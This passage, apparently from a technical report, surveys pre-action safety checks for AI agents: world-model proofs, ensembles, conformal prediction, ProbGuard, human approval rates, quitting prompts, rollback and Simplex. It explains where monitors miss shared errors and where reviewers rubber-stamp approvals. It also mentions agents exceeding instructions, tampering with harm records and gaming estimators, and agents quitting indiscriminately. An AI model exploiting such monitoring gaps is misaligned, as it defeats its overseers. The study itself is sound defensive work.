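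The proof holds only relative to the world model, so the proposal requires the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and preferably to err on the side of caution. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they could provide. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, which describes the emulators in most pre-action checks, is at level 1. Causal models fully audited by human experts are at level 3, and models formally derived from the laws of physics are at level 4.

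A safety proof can still be useful when the model is wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. For a 30-step plan, this minimum is 97% when *ε* is 0.1% and 55% when *ε* is 2%. The 55% matches the figure for long forecasts because the proof rules out mistakes in reasoning about the model but doesn't correct errors in the model itself.

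Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that formal verification only moves the problem, since somebody must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather put the effort into asking directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers formally verified that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof about the physical landing. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson adds that self-driving cars, despite heavy investment, come with no proof that they won't crash.

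Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be true without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the actual temperature is 20 degrees or 49. A safety proof needs limits that include whatever really happens, not an exact prediction. She would also monitor the system in use and switch it to a more cautious mode if observations contradict the model. Agustin Martinez Suñe objects that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the proposal makes, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm.

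In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that people can build such cautious models and still have them rule anything out. He approves of monitoring but thinks it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That objection to monitoring seems too strong, since a guarantee that depends on assumptions gives good reason to watch whether they hold. His objection to cautious models is harder to answer. A cautious model of the office agent's company could allow for the possibility that any account supports some unknown job. That model would be correct about finance-02, but it would also make the agent block every deletion.

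Dalrymple and colleagues answer more generally that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that theirs at least requires writing them down. This is an advantage when a reviewer can read the list and spot what is missing. They also argue that if an AI system is powerful enough to be a serious danger, its own planning shows that accurate world models are possible. But a model good enough for planning may be impossible to inspect, and they concede that modelling human behaviour may mean giving up either accuracy or clarity.

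The two sides disagree least about systems that people design for the purpose. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, responds to the objection that nobody can prove which DNA sequences are harmless to humans by proposing that a biosafety board list the permitted sequences and a simple gatekeeper block the production of any others. The proof then has to cover only the gatekeeper, although the board could still make a mistake. Similarly, a company could make its system reject any scheduled job that has not registered the account it uses. The agent would then have a complete list of jobs unless the registration system failed.

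Recent funding has also moved towards software. ARIA (2025), a British research agency whose Safeguarded AI programme Dalrymple founded, dropped its plan to select a dedicated machine-learning team after frontier models improved faster than expected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* now puts tools first, aiming for groups of AI agents to produce formally verified work quickly and at scale. Mathematical models fit software better than they fit people or organizations, so this work may well produce useful proofs without settling the dispute about the wider world.

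### People who trust a pass

A person who reviews an agent's actions may look less carefully once a check has passed them. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users missed the event more often than people working without it. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even though other instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. *Automation bias*, a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), found that wrong advice from medical decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Both studies are older than language-model agents, so the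 size of the effect may differ for them, but agents themselves sometimes seem to take a forecast of zero risk as reassurance.

The bias can cancel out the benefit of a check. Suppose a careful reviewer, working alone, catches 90 of the 100 harmful actions in the first example and lets 10 through. The company then adds the check, which passes 20 harmful actions. If the reviewer now catches only 10% of those, 18 get through instead of 10. To do as well as before, the reviewer has to catch at least half of the actions that the check missed, and those are likely to be hard to spot.

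Reviewers tend to become less careful with experience, because only about one passed action in 470 is harmful. A reviewer who reads 50 a day would typically go nine or ten working days between harmful ones, and might not notice the harm even then. A label such as "safe" probably makes this worse, because it gives the reviewer nothing to examine. If the message instead reports that the check found no scheduled job using finance-02 but could not determine which stored keys belong to it, the reviewer knows to look at the keys.

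## Using uncertainty estimates to limit forecast errors

A check can estimate how reliable a forecast is and hold back the action when the forecast seems too unreliable. To do this, it has to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world and remains however much anyone learns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model, so more data or a better model would reduce it.

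Suppose five models, trained on different records, estimate the risk of deleting three accounts. The numbers are invented.

| Account | The five estimates of harm | Average | Standard deviation | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| temp-04 | 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 5% | 0 | 5% |
| sales-11 | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 25% | 5% | 10 points | 25% |
| finance-02 | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |

The deletion tool has a fault that randomly damages a shared folder one time in twenty. This is the only risk in deleting temp-04, so the models' average forecast of 5% is correct, and nothing the agent could look up would change it. The average for sales-11 is also 5%, but this is 20 percentage points too low because only one model learned from records of sales accounts. Since the averages are the same, only the models' disagreement over sales-11 indicates that its forecast may be wrong.

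### Disagreement between models

A group of models that make the same forecast is called an ensemble. If *pᵢ* is model *i*'s estimate of harm and *p̄* is the average, the total uncertainty about whether harm will occur splits into two parts:

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) + variance of the *pᵢ*

The average on the right is the models' estimate of how much of the total is due to chance, and the variance measures how much the models disagree. The total is 0.0475 for both temp-04 and sales-11. All of it comes from chance for temp-04, while 0.0375 comes from chance and 0.01 from disagreement for sales-11.

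Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, turned uncertainty into a penalty. Their method trains an agent from a fixed set of records, without further trials in the real environment:

1. Train an ensemble on the records to predict the next state and the reward.
2. Let the agent practise inside the learned model, and at each imagined step estimate how wrong the model could be. Call this *u*(*s*, *a*).
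3. Subtract a penalty from the predicted reward *r*: *r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − *λu*(*s*, *a*)
4. Train the agent to get the highest penalized total.

The factor *λ* is large because one wrong prediction can affect every later step, as in the simulation lemma. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, *λ* is 0.9 / (1 − 0.9), or 9. If the model may have misplaced 2% of the probability, the penalty is 9 × 0.02, or 0.18, nearly a fifth of the largest reward possible in one step.

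Yu and colleagues prove that the agent's real total will be at least as high as its penalized total in the model, provided that *u* is never smaller than the model's true error for any state or action. Nobody can verify this condition without knowing the real environment, and the working version of MOPO estimates *u* by rules of thumb. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that the original experiments tried only one penalty, the largest amount of chance variation that any member predicted, and that other researchers added penalties based on disagreement in 2022. The best-known penalty for ignorance therefore began as a measure of predicted chance, which would penalize temp-04 even though its forecast is right.

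The agent can also accept a penalty if the predicted reward is large enough. MOReL, a similar method from the same year, instead ends the imagined session once uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in the penalty, because the agent can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. An agent can't return after deleting the only copy of a mailbox, so a hard limit seems better suited to irreversible actions.

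*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applied a MOPO-style penalty to real robots. Tests of the uncertainty estimates are less encouraging. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement among five models tracked their errors fairly well when the actions resembled the task they had learned (rank correlation 0.678), but hardly at all when the actions were random (0.027). Disagreement was therefore least informative for unfamiliar actions, where an agent most needs a warning.

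The uncertainty estimates can also be too small. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a robot model whose ensemble members share part of their network. Replacing them with independently trained models improved the estimates by a factor of about two. Even then, for predictions 100 steps ahead, ranges that should have contained the true outcome 68% of the time contained it 15% of the time.

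*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides the reducible error of an average ensemble member into a visible part, which pooling the members' predictions removes, and an invisible part, which remains after pooling and includes mistakes that all the members share. In the trends fitted to pairs of Qwen models, making the models ten times larger cuts the visible part by about 24% and the invisible part by about 47%. Disagreement between members should therefore reveal a larger share of the reducible error in larger models, at least for next-token prediction, which is what the study measured. But models that share most of their training before they diverge disagree much less, so several lightly adjusted copies of one model are a poor substitute for models trained separately.

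Disagreement between models can't reveal an error they all share, as the forecasts for finance-02 show. None of the training records mentions the stored key that the payment run uses, so all five models leave out the payment run and predict no harm. They are all wrong, but because they agree, a penalty based on disagreement is zero. Fifty more models trained on the same records would make the same prediction. This doesn't contradict MOPO's proof, which assumes that *u* is at least as large as the model's true error. Here *u* is 0 and the true error is as large as it can be.

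### Planning for the worst plausible model

Robust planning keeps a set of models and chooses the action whose worst result across the set is best:

choose the *a* that maximizes the minimum of *V*(*a*, *W*), over all models *W* in the set

Here *V*(*a*, *W*) is the value of action *a* if model *W* is correct. With invented values, and a 2% chance that the payment run uses finance-02, the office agent's choice looks like this:

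| Action | No job uses the account | The payment run uses it | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10 | −100 | 7.8 | −100 |
| Ask the finance staff first | 6 | 4 | 5.96 | 4 |
| Delete nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robust planner asks before deleting the account, whereas an agent that maximizes the average deletes it without asking. The equivalent rule for a pre-action check is to block an action if any model in the set estimates a probability of harm above the threshold.

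Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. Even if nobody knows which, the committee's highest estimate of harm is at least as high as the correct theory's. The method assumes that the committee includes the correct theory or one that predicts at least as much harm. It also gives a far-fetched theory as much influence as a well-supported one, so a single theory in which every deletion stops the payments would block all forty deletions.

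Bengio and colleagues therefore let the evidence decide which theories count:

1. Give each theory a prior probability, before seeing any data.
2. After each observation, multiply each theory's probability by the chance it had given to that observation, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep a theory if its probability is at least *α* times the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it.
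4. Use the highest probability of harm among the theories kept, and block the action if it exceeds *C*.

If *α* is less than *δ* times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, at every time and for every action:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept

The first calculation for finance-02 used a 90% probability that nothing relied on the account, 8% that an employee's mailbox did, and 2% that the payment run did. The chances of harm in these three cases were 0, 0.5 and 1. Treating the cases as separate theories gives estimates of harm that vary widely with *α*.

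| *α* | Theories kept | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nothing relies on it | 0 |
| 0.05 | Nothing relies on it; mailbox | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | All three | 1 |

The ordinary average is 0.06. With *α* at 0.1, the method meant to be cautious is less cautious than the average and would allow the deletion at a threshold of 0.05. The guarantee doesn't cover that value of *α*. If the payment theory is true and had a prior of 2%, 95% assurance (*δ* = 0.05) requires an *α* below 0.001. Choosing *α* correctly therefore requires knowing roughly how plausible the true theory seemed before any data came in.

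Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a small game with ten possible actions and 1,024 theories about their rewards. A reward above a certain level counted as harm and ended the game. With *α* close to 0, the check rejected almost every action, so both harm and reward were low. With *α* close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and harm was frequent. Values in between did about as well as the plain average, sometimes slightly worse. With high values of *α*, the estimates were usually too low for actions that had a 50% chance of causing harm. The estimates exceeded the true risk often enough overall, but mostly for less dangerous actions.

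The gate's threshold mattered too. With *C* at 0.1, even a check that used the true theory allowed frequent harm, because a game could last 25 actions. If each action carried a 10% risk, the chance of harm in a full game would be 93%.

The bound holds only if the true theory had some prior probability. If it was never among the candidates, and the observations are independent, the probability concentrates on whichever theories fit the data best overall. A theory that omits the payment run may fit nearly all of a company's records. If every candidate omits the payment run, the highest estimate of harm is 0, as it was with the ensemble.

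A related difficulty is that a theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when someone records it make the same predictions until the recording fails. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough *α* will probably keep both theories in the set until then, so the check could block a first attempt to tamper with the records, if the theory of real harm counts tampering as harmful. They haven't shown how to compute the bound for a large set of theories. They note that finding the set to keep is much harder than estimating the theories' probabilities, and that an agent might learn to find loopholes in an estimator trained for this purpose.

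### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to decide how wide a margin to leave around a new forecast, and it doesn't need a list of theories. Suppose the office agent has forecast the financial loss from each of 99 past deletions, and the company knows the real losses. The developer wants a limit that the real loss will exceed at most 10% of the time.

1. Give each past case an error score, here the real loss minus the forecast loss.
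2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take as the cutoff the score at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, where *N* is the number of past cases and *ε* the error target. This is 100 × 0.9, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score.
4. Add the cutoff to each new forecast. If it is $400 and the agent forecasts a loss of $100, the limit is $500.

If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions among them, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling in the first 90. This is true however bad the forecasts are, because a worse model gets a larger cutoff. It does require exchangeability, which means that the order of the old and new cases carries no information.

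The method doesn't limit how large the loss is in the other 10% of cases. It also needs many records to handle rare harm. An error target of 1% requires at least 99 past cases, and a target of 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer cases, the position given by the formula is beyond the end of the list, so there is no finite limit.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction in a robot planner called KnowNo. Told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic and a metal bowl are on the counter, the robot should ask which one. KnowNo works as follows:

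1. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds E, for an option not on the list.
2. The model gives each letter a probability.
3. On past cases, the error score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct letter, and the cutoff comes from these scores as above.
4. In a new case, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 minus the cutoff. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

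If the cutoff were 0.8, the system would keep every option with a probability of at least 0.2. A robot that gave the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30 would keep both, so it would ask which one to use.

In 50 trials of sorting toy food, a real robot arm succeeded 74% of the time against a target of 75%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It needed help in 92% of trials and at 58% of steps. A simpler rule, which added up the model's probabilities and was tuned to choose equally good plans, needed help at 72% of steps. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the plan, that its description of the scene is right, and that the person answers correctly. In a test of the weaker GPT-3.5 without the robot, plans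 still met the target, but requests for help rose from 67% to 86%. The models date from 2023, though the mathematics doesn't depend on the model.

More recent systems extend such methods to other agents. *CORA* (2026) is for agents that operate phones, and *G-CARB* (2026) addresses harm from combinations of actions.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

A 90% guarantee applies to the average over cases like the past ones. As with calibration, the limit can meet that average and still fail often in the cases that matter most. If a tenth of deletions involve finance accounts, the limit can fail for every one of them and still hold 90% of the time. A manager therefore learns almost nothing about finance-02 from the guarantee.

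Developers can calculate a separate cutoff for each group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), for example, proposes controlling the risk of language-model tool calls by role. But separate cutoffs require past cases from each group and knowledge of which groups matter.

The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of past cases. An unlucky set of 99 can make the cutoff too low for every later decision. In the usual mathematical model, the true coverage from 99 cases varies around 90%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter internal target so that they could be 99% confident that the cutoff from their particular set would achieve the stated success rate.

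The agent's own behaviour can break the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. If people chose the 99 deletions, an agent that selects accounts by login date will face a different mix of errors. Changing the agent to make it safer has the same effect. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), a cutoff is valid only for the policy that produced its data, so each policy update requires a correction. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) also describes a controller whose conformal margin makes it more cautious. The agents around it respond to that caution, which changes the errors the margin was based on.

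A small change can do considerable damage. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a limit on the error rate after a shift:

new limit = *ε* + (2*d* − *d*²) × *N* / (*N* + 1)

Here *d* is the share of probability that has moved between the old and new distributions of errors. With 99 cases, a 10% target and *d* = 5%, the limit rises to about 19.7%. The developer usually can't measure *d* before the new agent has acted.

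KnowNo avoids part of this difficulty by calibrating on whole sequences. Each past sequence contains the situations that follow from correct steps, and its score is based on the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step. As long as the robot acts correctly or gets help, it meets the same kind of situations. The guarantee can then cover the whole task if new tasks resemble the past ones.

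Other methods adjust for the shift directly. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) adds a margin based on how far other agents could change their behaviour after an update, which requires a known limit on their reactions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights past cases to reflect the agent's new choices, but this can't help if the new agent does things that appear in no past case. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a version that adjusts decisions over time and controls the long-run risk without assuming anything about where the cases come from. But the long-run average can stay low even if a disaster happens on the first day, and the adjustment depends on someone noticing the harm.

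### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard*, first released in August 2025 as Pro2Guard, estimates risk from recordings of how an agent behaves. It uses probabilistic model checking, which calculates the chance that a system described by states and transition probabilities will ever reach a forbidden state. For a household agent, the forbidden state might be having been out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on.

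1. An expert defines the facts that matter, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is a state.
2. The system records the agent's runs and counts how often each state follows each other state.
3. It turns the counts into probabilities. If state *i* occurred *nᵢ* times and was followed by state *j* in *nᵢⱼ* of them, the estimate is (*nᵢⱼ* + 1) / (*nᵢ* + *kᵢ*), where *kᵢ* is the number of states that could follow. The added 1 keeps a possible transition from getting a probability of zero just because no run included it.
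4. During a new run, it calculates the probability of staying safe from the current state and intervenes if this falls below a threshold *θ*.

Suppose the stove is on and the agent is outside the kitchen. At each step, it returns for good with probability 60%, stays away with probability 30% and exceeds the time limit with probability 10%. The chance that it eventually exceeds the limit is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or 14%. The probability of staying safe is therefore 86%, which would trigger an intervention if the threshold were 90%.

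The researchers tested this with a GPT-4o-mini agent on simulated household tasks. The system either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the unsafe rate expected if runs were cancelled at random until the completion rate fell to the same level.

| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Unsafe runs with random cancellation |
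|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | – |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 33.5% |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 28.1% |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 13.9% |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Warn, *θ* = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 32.7% |

Every setting did better than cancelling runs at random, so the estimates carried information about risk. But the strictest setting eliminated 82% of the completed tasks while preventing 94% of the unsafe runs. Warning the agent worked much better than stopping it at a similar completion rate, presumably because the agent could often find a safer way to finish.

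Given enough recorded runs, ProbGuard's calculated probability of staying safe is guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to be within 10 percentage points of the true one. For the household agent, the strongest form of this guarantee needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs. In tests on a simulated self-driving car, the strongest form was impractical, and a weaker form that covers only the property checked during a run needed 185 to 1,016 runs. The experiments used 30 runs per task, so the guarantee doesn't cover the results in the table. An event that happens in 1% of runs has a 74% chance of not appearing in any of 30 runs.

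More runs wouldn't help if the expert left out a fact that matters. The calculation assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and the guarantee doesn't cover poorly chosen states. In an office version with states only for "account active" and "files backed up", a run that deletes finance-02 and stops the payments would look the same as one that deletes an unused account.

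### Several guesses at the hidden state

A language-model agent usually has no ensemble, no list of theories and few records of past harm. It can still apply the idea behind robust planning to its picture of the present. Before deleting finance-02, the check would:

1. Ask a language model for several guesses at the hidden state that fit what the agent has seen. For instance, nobody uses the account, an employee on leave keeps a mailbox there, or a scheduled job signs in with it.
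2. Forecast the deletion's effects separately under each guess.
3. Estimate the probability of harm in each forecast.
4. Allow the deletion only if every estimate is acceptable, that is, if the highest *p̂*(*sₖ*, *a*) is at most *C*, where *sₖ* is the *k*th guess.

The rule works if at least one guess leads the agent to forecast as much harm as the deletion would actually cause. Suppose each guess has a 2% chance of including the payment run, independently of the others. Ten guesses then miss it 82% of the time, and the check would need 149 guesses to have a 95% chance of including it. If prompting the model for different ways the account might still be in use raises the chance per guess to 30%, ten guesses miss the payment run only 3% of the time. But a model required to describe a dangerous state can do so for almost any account, and the check will then block harmless deletions too. The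 check therefore needs a measure of how plausible each guess is, as in Bengio and colleagues' method, or a way to test the guesses. For example, the agent can test a guess that a scheduled job uses the account by searching the jobs.

A comparison in Ren and colleagues' experiments shows the limits of repeated sampling. They asked the language model to choose the robot's next step 20 times, varying the examples in the prompt. In some scenes, it never chose the correct step, so the estimated probability of that step was zero. Asking a person for help more often then improved the results only up to a certain point.

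Other recent systems track several possible states of the world as the agent works. *LAMB* (2026) trains an agent to keep a set of weighted hypotheses about its surroundings and to reweight them by how well each fits the result of the last action. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) uses a separate program to calculate a probability for each hidden state, and passes the language model only those probabilities, without the raw history. That program needs a model of how the environment changes and what the agent would observe, so it can't assign a probability to a dependency that its model omits.

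Researchers don't seem to have tested the full rule, in which an agent acts only if the forecast is acceptable under every guess. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related comparison, using three language models in two environments. Some planners committed to long plans based on assumptions about what they couldn't see, while others planned only over what they had observed. The two kinds of planner reached similar accuracy, but those that relied on assumptions failed more often along the way. Their assumptions helped them replan efficiently only when they had informative prior knowledge. The more cautious planners risked making many more calls to the language model.

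## What to do when the forecast cannot be trusted

When a check flags a forecast as unreliable, the agent still has to do something, even if it only stops. Its fallback is whatever it does instead of the planned action. Fallbacks have different drawbacks and work under different conditions.

| Fallback | What has to be true | Main cost | With finance-02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Doing nothing is safe | The task stays undone | Leave the account open |
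| Gather information | Some query would reveal the danger | Time and computing | Search the scheduled jobs |
| Ask a person | The person knows the missing fact and answers in time | Staff time and delay | Ask the finance staff |
| Choose a reversible version | Somebody notices the harm before the change becomes permanent | A weaker or later result | Disable the account for a month |
| Rehearse in a copy | The copy contains whatever would break | Building the copy | Delete the account in a test system |
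| Act with an undo ready | The undo covers every effect that matters | Storage and repairs | Save the account and its files first |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | The controller is safe from the present state | Lower performance | Run a fixed program that can only disable accounts |

E-Ledger's "query" and "probe" decisions gather information, for example, and KnowNo asks a person.

A reversible alternative is to disable all forty accounts for a month and then delete only the ones nobody missed. The agent doesn't need to know which accounts matter. If the payment run uses finance-02, the next run fails, somebody asks why, and an administrator turns the account back on, so the payments go out late. A month is long enough to catch this only because the run is monthly. It would be too short for an account that a job uses once a year, or for the former employee's files if the lawyers don't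 need them until next spring.

### When a fallback is worth its cost

Write *p* for the probability that the planned action causes a loss, *L* for the size of the loss and *c* for the cost of the fallback. The agent should fall back if:

*p* × *L* > *c*

If a deletion could cause a $100,000 loss and a review costs $20, the agent should ask for a review whenever it thinks the chance of the loss is more than 20 / 100,000, or one in 5,000.

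However, *p* comes from the forecast that the check has flagged as unreliable. If the forecast leaves out the payment run, *p* is zero and the rule never triggers a review. A developer could instead use past cases to set an upper limit on *p*. By the rule of three, lowering that limit to 0.02% takes 15,000 similar deletions without a loss, and few companies have such a record. So when a loss could be this large, the agent will need some fallback almost every time, and the developer has to work out which one is cheapest.

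The time spent on reviews adds up quickly. If 1,000 actions a day exceed the threshold and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews take about 167 hours a day, which is full-time work for 21 people. Cutting each review to ten seconds would reduce the total to under three hours, but nobody can find out what depends on finance-02 in ten seconds.

Disabling the account may cost less. Suppose disabling it adds $10 in administration and a late payment run costs $2,000. The expected cost of disabling is then 10 + 2,000*p*, compared with 100,000*p* for deleting, so disabling is better whenever *p* is above about 0.01%. It also takes nobody's time unless something breaks.

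The rule also assumes that the fallback always prevents the loss. If it works only a fraction *q* of the time, the agent should use it when *p* × *L* × *q* > *c*. There is now some evidence about *q* for human review.

### How often people approve

By default, Claude Code originally asked users before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, while its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

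Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Auto mode, in which a language model reviews the commands instead, blocked 937 of the same 1,053, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed six that testers had rejected.

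Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a study environment with nothing of their own to lose. The published results also don't show how many harmless commands each side rejected in this experiment. A careful ten-minute review would presumably catch more. But if a $20 review catches only 13.6% of dangerous deletions, the risk above which it is worth its price rises from 0.02% to about 0.15%. At a risk of 0.02%, each review would prevent an average of $2.72 in losses.

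People also remove the fallback when it annoys them. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests. Users were much more willing to object to a plan, rejecting 39% of those they saw. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than danger, but the figure suggests that one question about all forty accounts would get more attention than forty separate ones. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer single steps but interrupt the agent more often.

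An automated reviewer also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode returns to manual approval by the user, the kind of review that caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

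### Telling agents when to quit

An agent can also decide for itself to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* tested this on twelve models, counting one model as two because it ran both with and without extended reasoning. The 144 tasks gave harmless but incomplete instructions in risky settings such as banking and health records. Each model worked under three prompts: an ordinary one, one that mentioned the option to quit, and one that required the agent to quit if, for example, it couldn't rule out bad consequences for any available action.

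In one task, the user wants to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the ordinary prompt, the agent assumed the user meant the first. With the option to quit, it noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. With the explicit instructions, it stopped and asked which address to use.

A language model scored each session from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The option to quit alone raised safety by an average of 0.17 points, and the explicit instructions raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The table shows six of the models. The random-quitting column is calculated from the published figures, assuming that the agent quits the same share of tasks at random and otherwise behaves as it did with the ordinary prompt. Each task it quits gets a 3 for safety because it quits before doing anything.

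| Model | Safety, ordinary prompt | Safety, told when to quit | Tasks quit | Safety with random quitting | Helpfulness, ordinary prompt | Helpfulness, told when to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 72% | 2.45 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 58% | 2.11 | 1.16 | 0.85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.88 | 1.55 | 48% | 1.90 | 1.03 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | 19% | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
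| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 12% | 1.93 | 1.96 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 8% | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

Only GPT-5 did better than random quitting would have. The safety scores of the other five are therefore not evidence that they could tell which tasks to quit. One reason may be that agents often quit only after doing something risky.

The small loss of helpfulness is weaker evidence of selectivity than it seems. An agent that abandoned 72% of its tasks at random should have become much less helpful, but most of the models had little helpfulness to lose. They started near 1, which the scoring guide defines as "some small chance" of having done the job. A polite refusal may also have earned some credit, because a clear explanation of what the agent still needs counts towards the score. And since every task was risky, we can't tell from the study how often the same instructions would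 make an agent abandon ordinary work. Qwen3-32B both emulated the results of the agents' actions and did the scoring.

### Undo and rollback

An undo mechanism lets an agent act now and correct a mistake later. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), an agent can always restore its own beliefs by cutting its history back to an earlier point, but it can restore the outside world only if the actions it took have inverses.

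Recent systems undo an agent's actions in several ways. *POLAR* (2026) describes two that borrow from databases. SagaLLM writes a compensating action for each step when it plans the work, and runs those actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions, and an undo agent uses a severity score to decide whether to reverse them. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's history and its environment together, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it.

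In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent itself asks for a rollback, for instance when its work "rest[s] on an assumption you now believe is wrong". Asking for a rollback helps only if the agent comes to doubt the assumption. An agent that still believed finance-02 was unused would have no reason to ask for one.

Few systems can reverse their effects on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in just 27, and some of those only correct a stored fact or repair a half-finished task. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the state before any destructive action, but acknowledges that this can't recall a sent email or a published message, and recommends human approval for such irreversible actions.

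The office agent could back up finance-02 and restore all its files intact a week later, but the staff would still have gone a week without pay. The backup also has to survive the action, which the snapshots Grigorev was relying on did not.

### Simplex: handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers who build aircraft and robots have a standard design, called the Simplex architecture, for using a controller they can't verify. An advanced controller runs the system, a simple safety controller can take over, and a decision module switches between them.

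*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it meets every safety limit, and as recoverable if the safety controller, starting from that state, can keep the system safe from then on. Recoverability is stricter. If a car is driving at full speed towards a wall one metre away, its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but not recoverable because no controller can prevent the crash.

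The decision module must switch while recovery is still possible. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 5), or 40 metres, to stop. If the module checks ten times a second, the car covers two metres between checks, so the module must start braking no later than 42 metres from an obstacle.

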